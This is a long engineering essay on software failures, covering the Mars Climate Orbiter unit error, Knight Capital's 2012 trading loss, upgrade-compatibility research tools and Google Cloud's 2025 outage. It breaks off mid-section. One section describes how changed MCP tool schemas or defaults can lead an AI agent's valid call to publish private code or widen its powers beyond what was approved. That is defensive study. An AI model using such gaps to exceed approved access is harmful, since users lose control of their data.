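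Weiler's emphasis seems the better one for preventing another loss. The board advised the Mars Polar Lander team to verify its units throughout the spacecraft's design and operation, and to audit the data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin. NASA still lost the lander on 3 December 1999, probably because of the false touchdown signal from its legs, which unit checks could not have prevented. Both faults involved information that one group of engineers had and another needed. The board had good reason to name the units, since correct ones would have saved the orbiter and they were much easier to fix than the project's communication, but they were a poor guide to the next failure.

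### What typed units or an end-to-end test would have caught

The unit appeared only in the specification, not in the file. In Ekelund's sample file for Mars Global Surveyor, a typical entry reads `IMPULSE BIT= 0.44000`. The same impulse in pound-seconds would be about 0.099, which fits the same eight columns and looks just as reasonable. The specification lists "None" under its heading for features that protect against or detect failures.

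Some programming languages and libraries support typed units, which make a number's unit part of its type. If a programmer declares an impulse in newton-seconds, the compiler rejects or converts a value in pound-seconds. Checking only the kind of quantity would have missed the orbiter's error, because both units measure impulse.

Typed units could have helped at the point where, by the developers' account, the conversion was lost. A programmer inserting the manufacturer's equation would have had to state the unit of its result before the program would compile. This would have raised the question of units, although a programmer who assumed newton-seconds without checking would still have got it wrong. The protection also ends when a program writes a plain number to a text file. To extend it to the file, SM_FORCES would have had to write the unit beside each value, and the navigation software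 would have had to check it. A fixed "newton-seconds" label would not have helped, because the program would have printed it beside the wrong number.

An end-to-end test runs a known thruster firing through the whole chain, from the spacecraft's data to the calculated trajectory, and compares the result with the right answer. At a press conference in November 1999, Stephenson said the board believed such a test would have caught the error. As with Ariane 5, the project had tested parts of the system without running the real parts together. Lockheed Martin could not have done the full test alone, because the trajectory code was 20 years old and nobody outside JPL could run or inspect it, according to a passage Leveson quotes from the board. The board recommended that the engineers who use ground software sign off on it, and that the lander's team review every ground program, new or reused,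 for suitability and correct data transfer.

Such a test depends on correct reference values. The testers of SM_FORCES had compared its output with values calculated by hand and found no difference because both contained the error. A longer test against the same values could also have missed it. The metric calculation on board the orbiter would have been a better reference because its software did not contain the error.

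Checking against the spacecraft's actual motion is better still. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* recommended checking the assumed small forces in flight, either with a calibration early in the journey or with another sensor on board. Engineers could, for example, turn a spacecraft so that its thrusters push directly towards or away from Earth, fire them, and measure nearly the whole effect by Doppler tracking. This would reveal a wrong unit as well as a thruster weaker than its manufacturer had stated, which a check on units would miss.

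## Knight Capital, 2012: a reused flag and one server left behind

Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because one of its eight order-routing servers still ran an old version of the software. Knight had given an old flag a new meaning. Seven servers used the new meaning, but on the eighth the flag started a feature that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier and that no longer had a working way to stop.

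In 2012, Knight's trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the incident, and most of what follows comes from its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested this account. The SEC wrote the order to establish which rules Knight had broken, and left out much that an engineer would want to know.

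### How an abandoned feature stayed on the servers

The software, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders, known as parent orders, from other parts of Knight's system. It filled each parent order by sending one or more child orders to exchanges and other trading venues.

Power Peg was an old feature of SMARS. When Knight used it, a function counted how many shares of the parent order had already traded and stopped the code from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order could still trigger it.

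In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS, apparently to use it in another application. The move disconnected the function from Power Peg, which could still send child orders but could no longer detect when it had sent enough. Nobody retested Power Peg, and since nobody meant to use it again, the fault had no visible effect for seven years. The developers of the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software say they lost a unit conversion in a similar way.

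In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) prepared a Retail Liquidity Program, which was due to start on 1 August and offered better prices to attract individual investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Eligible orders needed a flag to select this code, and the developers reused the flag that had once selected Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that setting the flag to "yes" would select only the new code.

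The SEC does not say why Knight reused the flag. Convenience is a likely reason, since a new flag might have meant changing every component that passed orders along. The old one had been unused for nine years and probably looked available. Unlike an ordinary feature flag, it was sent with each order, so it was part of the interface contract between SMARS and the components that sent it orders. The reuse changed the flag's meaning but not its format, so a server with the old code would accept the flag without error and act on its old meaning.

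Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers each day, but a technician did not copy it to the eighth server, and nobody noticed. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software, but the SMARS group had none and did not require a second technician to check the work.

### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares arrives through the retail program with its flag set to "yes", and SMARS divides it into child orders of 100 shares each. (Knight's average trade that morning was about 99 shares.)

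On an updated server, the flag selects the new retail code. The server sends a child order for 100 shares, and when that order fills, 900 shares of the parent order remain. After ten such child orders have filled, no shares remain and the server stops sending orders.

On the eighth server, the same flag selects Power Peg. The server sends a child order for 100 shares, which also trades. But the function that should count those shares is no longer connected to Power Peg, so the code treats the whole order as still unfilled and sends another child order. The table shows what happens to the order on both servers.

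| Child orders traded | Shares bought | Updated server: shares left to buy | Eighth server: shares apparently left to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 (stops) | 1,000 |
| 11 | 1,100 | – | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | – | 1,000 |

Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled but did not send this information to SMARS, so the eighth server would keep sending child orders until a person intervened. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, published days after the incident, cites two anonymous people who said that the old software multiplied trades by one thousand. There is no such multiplier in the SEC's account. The number of child orders depended on how long the code ran and how fast the market filled them.

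### Forty-five minutes of trading

Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders from customers. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. That averages nearly 19,000 trades and almost 1.9 million shares per parent order.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It also had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Its buying had pushed up the prices it paid and its selling had pushed down the prices it received, so it would have lost money on many of these positions as soon as it tried to get out of them.

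Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, though the final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. The firm first estimated the loss at $440 million, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). In its third-quarter results, Knight reported $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees.

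Knight could not undo most of the trades. The TRADE, a financial news site, reported that NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. The exchange cancelled only trades priced at least 30% away from the opening price, according to Bloomberg News. On 6 August, investors led by the investment bank Jefferies rescued Knight with $400 million in return for preferred shares that would convert into most of the company. Knight's share price had fallen from $10.33 the day before the incident to below $3.

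### The warnings that Knight missed

The first signs of trouble appeared before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Knight was already receiving orders for the retail program from customers who wanted to trade before the opening. These were separate from the 212 orders that later caused the loss. Between 8:01 and 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled".

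Nobody acted on the messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The wording was also a poor warning, because a reader would have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after its retirement, and to see that a message calling it disabled meant a server was still trying to use it. The SEC's description of the messages as a "potential opportunity" to find the fault seems about right.

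After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order, including Power Peg's extra trades. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions but not their limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and generated no automatic alerts.

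Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while SMARS continued to trade. Bloomberg News reported that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause, and that the delay puzzled some people in the industry, who said a firm can typically switch off a trading program at once.

### Why the rollback made things worse

While searching for the problem, Knight's staff uninstalled the new retail code from the seven servers that had it, which were the only ones working correctly. This made Power Peg available on those servers too, and further parent orders activated it there.

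The engineers had reason to go back to the old version of SMARS, since trading had gone wrong on the day the new program started and the old version had been safe the week before. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay on a blog about running web services, asks whether anyone should be surprised that engineers who had just installed new code tried going back to the last version that worked.

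But the old version had been safe only with the orders it received before the rollout. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, so presumably nothing had set the flag to "yes" since. By 1 August, orders were arriving with the flag set, which the new code could handle. They kept arriving after the rollback, so the other servers were now running old code on flagged orders, as the eighth already was.

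A rollback is safe only if the inputs also revert or the old version can handle the new ones. AWS guidance tells engineers introducing a new data format to update the programs that read it before the programs that write it, and to roll back in the reverse order. SMARS read the flag, and other components presumably set it. Before uninstalling the new code, Knight's staff would have had to stop those components from setting the flag and deal with any flagged orders already waiting. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been simpler and quicker.

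AWS recommends splitting such a change into two deployments. The "Prepare" phase updates every server to read the new format while still writing the old one. In the "Activate" phase, usually a few days later, servers start writing the new format. If something goes wrong then, engineers can undo the second phase, and the servers will still read both formats. They cannot safely undo both phases once servers have written data in the new format.

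Knight's timetable already resembled a two-phase deployment, since installation began five days before the program opened, but it lacked a check between the phases. AWS warns that many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of machines have taken the change, and an engineer there describes confirming it on every server during one large update. Knight also had less room for error than AWS does in its example. A server that cannot read a new file format usually fails with an error, whereas Knight's eighth server read the flag without error and began to trade.

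Testing a rollback in advance can expose this kind of fault. AWS engineers update about half the machines in a test environment, then the rest, and then return them all to the old version, with simulated traffic running throughout. If Knight had done this with flagged orders in the traffic, Power Peg would have started on the half that still ran the old code, and again during the rollback. According to a paper about Amazon's DynamoDB database, quoted in Willison (2022), teams often miss the rollback procedure in testing, and a system may not return to its original state after a rollback.

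### The controls that the SEC found missing

The SEC brought its case under its *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. A broker must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset capital limits, are wrongly priced or too large, or appear to be duplicates. It must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

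Most of Knight's order checks ran before orders reached SMARS. Those checks could not have caught this failure, because the 212 parent orders were ordinary and the excess arose inside the router. One control limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened and were intended for the opening auction.

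The SEC found that Knight had no adequate way to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. For the 1,000-share order described above, such a comparison could have stopped the eleventh child order, which brought the total to 1,100 shares. The check would not have needed any information about Power Peg, flags or software versions.

Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block new orders. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block orders. Knight's final positions totaled about $6.65 billion, so they grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. A firm-wide limit would have been much higher, but positions would still have reached $100 million in about 40 seconds. Knight knew how to build such a control, since it already had an automatic shutdown for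 some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The third gap was that staff had no procedures for responding to a serious incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault may take an hour, but staff can disconnect a system without a diagnosis. With a rule that allowed this, even at the risk of stopping legitimate trades, they could have disconnected the system first and diagnosed the fault afterwards.

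Knight had a warning about its controls the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's operating hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether other systems could send erroneous orders. When it assessed itself against the new rule, it listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

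Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It charged that Knight's certification under the rule was faulty, because the chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. It also charged Knight with breaking short-selling rules by neither marking its short sales as short nor arranging to borrow the shares.

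Some of these findings have a clearer basis in the Market Access Rule than others. The rule explicitly requires capital limits that reject orders, but it does not mention installing software or leaving unused code on a server. The SEC treated those failures as breaches of a general duty to manage the "financial, regulatory, and other risks" of market access. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, says the findings about software and unused code resembled the requirements of Regulation SCI, a separate set of rules on critical systems that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. The note advised other brokers to read the order closely because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the Market Access Rule.

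The rule remains in force. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that in 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) for weak checks on orders between November 2021 and April 2026. One check on order size had a limit too high to be effective. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which seems to describe the same case, adds that a price check did not cover orders that clients had amended electronically.

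### Removing one link at a time

If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the reused flag could not have started it on the eighth server, or on the other seven after the rollback. Some orders might not have reached the retail program, but the loss would not have happened. Using a new flag for that program would probably also have prevented the loss, as long as the old code ignored or rejected flags it did not recognise.

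If Knight had left the counting function in place, the accident would have been trivial. The eighth server would have filled its orders by an obsolete method, perhaps at slightly worse prices, and then stopped. The SEC suggests that Knight should have had a written procedure for retesting Power Peg in 2005. This is a weaker remedy, because a test would only have revealed the fault, and someone would still have had to repair or delete the feature.

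Copying the new code to the eighth server would have prevented the loss on 1 August, but the old code would have remained a danger. If Knight had then uninstalled the retail code during trading because of some unrelated fault, flagged orders would have reached the old code on all eight servers at once. The SEC says that having a second technician check the installation could have averted the events, but that check would not have fixed this problem.

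Knight might have prevented the loss if someone had understood the e-mails within 89 minutes and updated the eighth server or taken it out of service. Avoiding the rollback would only have reduced the loss, because the eighth server was already sending orders when staff began to look for the fault. The SEC does not give the time of the rollback or the number of trades that followed it, so the reduction cannot be calculated. Disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million at the average rate, and probably to less, since only one server was malfunctioning at first. A firm-wide capital limit of $100 million would have reduced the loss further, to about $7 million if it had stayed in proportion to the positions.

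Kitchen Soap objects to this kind of reasoning, arguing that saying what people should have done does not explain why their actions made sense to them, and that a huge loss makes earlier decisions look worse than they were. The essay lists questions the SEC's order leaves open, such as why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code, and whether staff had seen similar e-mails on ordinary days. The answers matter for choosing a remedy. If a deployment tool had wrongly reported that every server was up to date, a second technician looking at the same report would also have approved the deployment.

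The objection applies less to the missing capital limit. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that the SEC had required brokers to have such limits well before the accident. Knight could have set one without anyone remembering Power Peg or guessing which part of the software would fail.

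## Failures while old and new versions run together

Every rolling upgrade deliberately runs old and new versions together, which happened at Knight by mistake when one of its eight servers kept the old code. Versions can also conflict without running at the same time, because a new program often has to read files that the old one saved. Zhang and colleagues took their 123 upgrade failures from eight open-source systems that store or process data across many machines. They left out any bug that would also appear on a fresh installation of the new version.

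### What went wrong in 123 upgrades

The researchers searched the projects' public bug trackers for valid, resolved reports with the word "upgrade" in the title or, for reports from 2018 onward, anywhere in the text. They then drew reports at random, one from each system per round, and discarded those that weren't about upgrade failures. Four of the projects ran out of eligible reports, so the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS supplied 82 of the 123 cases.

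This sample can't show how often upgrades fail. Users may not report a failure if they can avoid it by going back to the old version, and the search missed reports that used different words. The trackers also include faults that developers found in their own tests, so some of the 123 failures never harmed a user. Closed systems, such as those inside the large cloud companies, may fail differently.

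The upgrade failures were unusually serious. Of these, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of every kind. The earlier study covered a partly different set of systems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But in the seven projects with a five-level priority scale, developers also gave the top rating to 38% of upgrade failures and only 10% of other bugs in the same trackers.

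In 34 cases the whole cluster (the group of machines that make up the system) went down. Some of these systems keep a standby for the master, the machine that coordinates the others. When an upgrade bug crashed the master, the standby crashed too because it ran the same code on the same data. Ariane 5's two inertial units had failed together in a similar way.

Of the 112 failures that the researchers could date, 70 (63%) surfaced only after release.

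Of the 123 failures, 77 came from two versions with incompatible assumptions about the same data. The data was in storage in 60% of these cases and in network messages in 40%. Most often, one version could not parse what the other had written. In 27 cases, the two versions interpreted the data differently.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the upgrade procedure conflicted with the system's normal work. For example, when a storage machine in HDFS signals that it is restarting, the program writing to it waits 30 seconds, which is enough for an ordinary restart but usually too short for an upgrade. If the wait runs out, the program marks the machine as permanently bad, and new data may end up with too few copies.

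### A missing ID, a misread message and lost files

Mesos shares a cluster's machines among several applications. An agent program on each worker machine saves a checkpoint to disk so that it can recover after a restart. (A checkpoint here is a saved record of the system's state, not a saved AI model.) A user upgrading from version 0.22 to 0.25 reported the crash known as MESOS-3834, and traced it through three versions in a ticket on Apache's bug tracker:

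1. Version 0.22 saved its record of an application without an ID.
2. Version 0.23 included a compatibility check that tolerated the missing ID, but it did not rewrite the old file.
3. Version 0.24 no longer had that check. It read the file from 0.22, found no ID and crashed.

Every agent with such a file crashed in the same way. Upgrading one version at a time did not prevent the crash, because 0.23 left the old file unchanged. Removing the check in 0.24 was safe only if no files from 0.22 remained, and 0.23 did not ensure that.

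The second failure, CASSANDRA-4195, involved messages instead of files. Cassandra has no master, so its machines share information through "gossip" messages. These include an ID for the schema, which describes the database's tables. Developers changed the type of ID in a new version. During a rolling upgrade, the first updated machine sent out gossip with the new type of ID. The old machines accepted it and started a schema migration to update their own schemas to match. They could not parse the new ID, so they all got stuck in the migration and the cluster stopped working.

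This fault damaged no stored data, and service could return to normal once every machine had the new version. Pausing the upgrade, a natural response to trouble, would have prolonged the outage. The developers added a version check that rejects the unfamiliar data. Since the old machines misread that data, operators presumably had to install the check on them before starting the upgrade.

HDFS spreads the contents of files over many machines, and a master keeps a directory of which files exist and where, which it periodically saves to a file called the fsimage. In newer versions, the directory includes inodes, which are numbered records for each file and folder, and a map for finding them. The bug HDFS-5988 occurred when a new version loaded an fsimage saved by an older version without inodes. The new version recreated all the files in memory but did not fill in the map. When it later saved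 its own fsimage, it used the empty map and left the inodes out. The next attempt to load that fsimage failed, and the whole file system became inaccessible.

According to the ticket on Apache's tracker, the fault was in the code for reading the old format, and internal testing found it. A quick test could have missed it, because the files were still there right after the upgrade and the loss appeared only after the new version had saved the directory and loaded it again. Haohui Mai, an HDFS developer, later wrote that the repair covered images from one format version onwards but not older ones, which the upgrade corrupted in the same way.

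### Testing two versions at once

Four of the eight projects had some upgrade tests, but these used small, specially written workloads and did not systematically try different pairs of versions. Cassandra was one of the four, and one of its developers wrote in a bug report, "Our coverage of upgrade scenario is really bad". Users or developers found nearly 80% of Cassandra's upgrade failures after release, the highest share in the study.

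The failures were easy to reproduce. None needed more than three machines, and nearly 90% occurred every time, without special timing. Running the project's standard stress test with default settings during an upgrade exposed half of them.

Zhang's group built a tool called DUPTester around these findings. It simulates a three-machine cluster on one computer, with each simulated machine in a container, an isolated package that holds one version of the software and everything it needs. To upgrade a machine, the tool swaps its container for one with the newer version and hands over the saved data. It tries three situations for each pair of versions:

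- a full-stop upgrade, after the old version has done some work and saved its data
- a rolling upgrade, with work arriving while both versions are running
- new machines joining a cluster that still runs the old version.

DUPTester takes its workload from tests that the developers have already written. Stress tests consist of ordinary user commands, so the tool can run them directly. Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program from the inside, are harder to reuse. DUPTester translates some of them into user commands, but the group built this translator only for Cassandra. The tool also runs unit tests on the old version and checks whether the new version can start from the data they leave behind.

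DUPTester found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, 14 of which crashed the upgraded machine. In one of them, Cassandra 4.0 would not start if it found tables in a certain old storage format, but before stopping it wrote log files that version 3.11.4 could not read. If an operator then went back to 3.11.4, that version crashed too.

Testing every pair of versions would take a lot of work. A project with 20 versions has 190 pairs, but only 19 of them are consecutive. Zhang and colleagues found that testing consecutive major or minor versions was enough to expose more than 80% of the failures, probably because a format usually changes in a single release, so the versions just before and after the change are already incompatible. Another 9% required a gap of two versions.

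The Mesos crash shows how such a gap arises. Version 0.23 could read files from 0.22, and 0.24 could presumably read files that 0.23 had created itself, so tests of both consecutive pairs might pass. A test that carried one set of files through each upgrade in turn would expose the fault without the need to test every pair of versions.

The group's second tool, DUPChecker, compares the data format definitions from two versions of a program and reports dangerous changes, without running the software. Many projects define these formats with a library such as Google's Protocol Buffers. A developer lists the fields of a message, and the library generates the code to write and read it. In the database HBase, for instance, version 2.3.3 added a required field to a message that 2.2.0 wrote without it, so the upgraded master crashed when it read the old data. The tool can also detect some risky changes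 to numbered lists. HDFS developers once inserted a new storage type in the middle of such a list, which shifted the number of every later type by one.

DUPChecker found 878 incompatibilities in the library-defined formats of seven systems. Of these, 700 would certainly cause a failure if one version wrote the data and the other read it, although some of that data may never pass between versions in practice. Only nine of the 77 incompatibilities in the original study involved formats of the kinds the tool can check, while 41 involved formats that the projects' programmers had written their own code to read. The researchers discovered after building DUPChecker that similar checkers for library-defined formats already existed, yet hundreds of these faults had remained in the code.

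### Choosing which stored data to test

DUPTester can only be as thorough as the tests it reuses. It triggered a third of the known failures in a random sample of only 15, so the true rate could be well above or below that. Han and colleagues, including two members of the earlier team, built UpFuzz to generate new tests automatically. They focus on incompatible stored data and count Google Cloud's June 2025 outage as an example, though it also involved code that had never run.

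UpFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that generates many random inputs, keeps those that trigger new behavior, and varies them further. Fuzzers need to run many tests quickly, but upgrades are slow. Even with almost no data, an upgrade took 31 seconds for Cassandra, 90 for HBase and 145 for HDFS. At 31 seconds each, one test cluster could perform fewer than 2,800 upgrades a day, whereas these systems can often handle hundreds of thousands of ordinary commands per second. UpFuzz therefore runs each test on the old version first, then decides whether the test is worth running through an upgrade.

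To make that decision, UpFuzz has to identify which data matters. Before testing begins, it analyses the old version's code and works backwards from every instruction that writes to disk, to find which data in memory eventually ends up there. Some data gets there indirectly, as when Cassandra copies the description of a table into other tables, which it then saves. UpFuzz also compares the two versions' definitions of this data to find what has changed.

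While a test runs, UpFuzz inspects data after its last modification and before it is written to disk. It looks for properties that could cause errors in the code that later reads the data, such as an empty list, a value at the edge of a block, or two values that happen to be equal. The researchers based these categories on 12 known upgrade failures. UpFuzz always performs the upgrade if a test produces a new property, but skips it for some of the other tests. It gives priority to properties close to a changed definition.

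UpFuzz also looks for unusual combinations of properties. The Cassandra fault that returned two rows instead of one occurred only when a table had both a deleted last column and a row ending exactly at the edge of a storage block. Conventional fuzzers look for inputs that make the program run new lines of code, and neither condition does that. UpFuzz can detect when a table meets both conditions. To keep the number of combinations manageable, it considers only those that include one of the rarest properties.

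After an upgrade, UpFuzz looks for crashes and errors. It also sends the same read commands to the old and new versions and compares the results, which can reveal a fault that produces no error message.

The tool found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs, eight in Cassandra, four in HBase and three in HDFS. Six crash the cluster and four lose or corrupt data. Developers have confirmed eight of the 15. One bug brings back deleted data after an upgrade if a user has created a row and an index, emptied the table and then removed the index. Another occurs when a user deletes a column that contains data and then adds one with the same name but a different type. Developers are unlikely to test either sequence, though a real database could easily go through both over several years.

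DUPTester missed most of these bugs. Many appear only after an unusual sequence of commands that no existing test contains. In others, the new version gives a wrong answer without crashing, and DUPTester detects only crashes, exceptions and error messages. Zhang's group had found that 70% of reported upgrade failures have obvious symptoms, but people are more likely to notice and report a crash than a slightly wrong answer, so silent faults may be more common than this figure suggests.

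The evidence for UpFuzz's method of choosing tests is good but limited. UpFuzz found seven of the 15 bugs only when its analysis of stored data was switched on, and a conventional fuzzer that the same researchers built for comparison missed all seven. But each configuration ran only three times, for 24 hours, and UpFuzz could not trigger two of the seven consistently within that time. The evaluation also covered only full-stop upgrades of small clusters, so UpFuzz has not been shown to find faults like CASSANDRA-4195, which occur only while two versions are exchanging messages. DUPTester tests rolling upgrades, and Han and colleagues describe the two tools as complementary.

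### Readers first, then writers

Developers can prevent many of these failures by changing data formats in a safe order. Confluent, which sells software for the messaging system Kafka, calls a format change backward compatible if new software can read old data, and forward compatible if old software can read new data. A rolling upgrade needs both kinds of compatibility when every machine reads and writes data. A rollback needs forward compatibility because the old version may have to read data that the new version saved.

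Suppose a program stores each user's name, and a new version adds a favourite colour, with green as the default. The new version fills in green when it reads an old record, and the old version ignores the colour when it reads a new one, so the change is compatible in both directions. Without a default, the new version could not handle an old record, which is essentially what went wrong with HBase's required field.

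If a change is only backward compatible, developers usually update readers first and then writers, as in AWS's "Prepare" and "Activate" phases, and then remove the old format. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)* gives the example of enlarging a number field from 32 bits to 64. A program with the old definition keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so it would read 5,000,000,000 as 705,032,704, with no error. The guide therefore advises developers to write only numbers that fit in 32 bits until they have installed the new definition everywhere. It generally advises against such a change if people outside the organisation use the format, because the developers cannot know when everyone has updated.

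The Mesos failure came from removing the old format. Removal is safe only when no old data remains, so developers must either convert the old files or keep the code that reads them. Reusing the name or number of a removed field can also cause trouble. Developers using Protocol Buffers are advised to reserve the number so that nobody can give it a new meaning. A rule like this would have forbidden Knight's reuse of its Power Peg flag.

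Automatic checks of these rules can miss incompatible formats. Confluent's software can reject an incompatible format before anyone uses it, but by default it compares a new format only with the one immediately before it. Catching a case like the Mesos crash requires a stricter setting, which compares the new format with all earlier ones. Version numbers can also cause failures. HDFS developers raised the format number of version 0.20 from 19 to 31. Later software treated any file numbered above 24 as compressed, so it failed to read the uncompressed files from 0.20.

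Developers also misjudge compatibility. In *Make HDFS-14617 (fsimage sub-sections) off by default*, O'Donnell, who developed a new fsimage layout, corrects his earlier statement that older versions could load it. He proposes shipping the layout switched off, so that operators can upgrade first and turn it on when they no longer expect to return to the old version. Anu Engineer, another HDFS developer, had suggested the same approach for new features in general, pointing to HBase, where operators enable them with a separate command after the upgrade. This approach adds a feature flag, which carries the usual risks if it stays in the code too long, but it lets operators install a new version before they start writing data that older versions can't read.

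Kubernetes fixes the upgrade order for whole programs as well as data. Operators update its central server first, one minor version at a time, then the other control programs, and then the agents on each machine. Kubernetes' *KEP-3935* proposed letting the agents fall three minor versions behind the server instead of two, and called for testing the wider gap.

### Version skew in AI services and agent tools

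An AI model can also run on machines that differ from one another. In August and September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, as InfoQ (2025) reports from Anthropic's account. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, explains that Anthropic had separate servers for very long inputs and that routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server tended to stay there.

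The servers differed in configuration but, as far as the published accounts show, not in version, so this was not strictly version skew. It still made diagnosis difficult, as a half-finished upgrade can. Some users had persistent problems while others had none, and the faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic wrote that the mix of reports did not point to a single cause.

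Version skew in the strict sense is better documented for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as a program that creates a code repository. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool server provides a schema listing each tool's arguments, and the model uses it to write a call. The schema is therefore part of an interface contract, but the server's developers can change it without consulting anyone who uses it.

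*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) uses GitHub's MCP server to demonstrate the danger. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a repository-creation call that specifies only a name, but 1.3.0 creates a public repository and 1.4.0 a private one. Suppose a model reads the schema from 1.4.0 and omits the privacy setting because the default is what the user wants. If the call then reaches a machine that still runs 1.3.0, or the operator has just rolled back, the user's code goes into a public repository and no error appears.

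The researchers showed this with the released software, recording its requests without creating real repositories. They do not report that it has happened to a user. They also found that a call explicitly asking for a private repository had the same effect on both versions, so an agent can avoid this problem by stating any setting that affects security.

That precaution does not help if the server's behaviour changes while its schema stays the same. DBHub, a tool for working with databases, has a read-only mode. In version 0.22.2, a call in that mode could still change the database. Version 0.22.6 had the same schema but rejected the same call in all five trials.

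An update can also cause trouble even when it follows the compatibility rules. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines updates that keep every old call valid but give an agent more power. For example, one server for automating mobile devices added arguments for local file paths to dozens of its tools. A new optional argument does nothing in an ordinary program until a programmer uses it, but an agent may start using it as soon as the model receives the new schema. The tool may then be able to do more than it could when someone approved it.

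Such changes appear to be common. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised to clients, and that 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The public registry that lists the servers does not keep versions of their tool definitions. The census recommends that it keep them and show clients what has changed. These measures would have exposed the new default in GitHub's server and the added file paths, but not the change in DBHub, which only a test of the tool's behaviour could reveal.

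## Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025: code paths that had never run

Google Cloud failed on 12 June 2025, and Cloudflare failed on 18 November and 5 December, because code already running on their machines received data or settings it had never received in live service. These programs were still in use, unlike Power Peg, which Knight had abandoned. Most of each program ran constantly, but the fault was in a branch, or a combination of conditions, that ordinary traffic never reached.

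### Google Cloud, 12 June: a check that nothing triggered

Before Google's cloud services handle a request from another company's program, a program called Service Control checks that the sender has permission and has not exceeded a quota. Service Control runs in each region and uses policies stored in a database there. Policy changes reach every region's database within seconds.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. From 29 May, Google installed a version of Service Control with additional quota checks, one region at a time. The faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the normal operation engineers saw in every region showed only that the rest of the program still worked.

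At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Google added a policy change that accidentally contained blank fields. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no error handling for this, so Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. This happened in every region because they all had the new code and policy.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and used a "red button" to switch off the new checks everywhere within 40 minutes. In some large regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted together that they overloaded the database, and the us-central-1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Service Control didn't make each copy wait for a random and increasing time before retrying, which is a standard precaution. Whole regions rarely restart at once, which may be why nobody had noticed the omission.

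### Why the staged rollout found nothing

In a staged rollout, engineers install a new version on a few machines and watch for errors before continuing. Suppose it contains a branch that runs on one request in a million and always crashes. If the first region handles ten million requests a day, engineers should expect about ten crashes on the first day. The chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000, so the rollout will almost certainly stop in that region.

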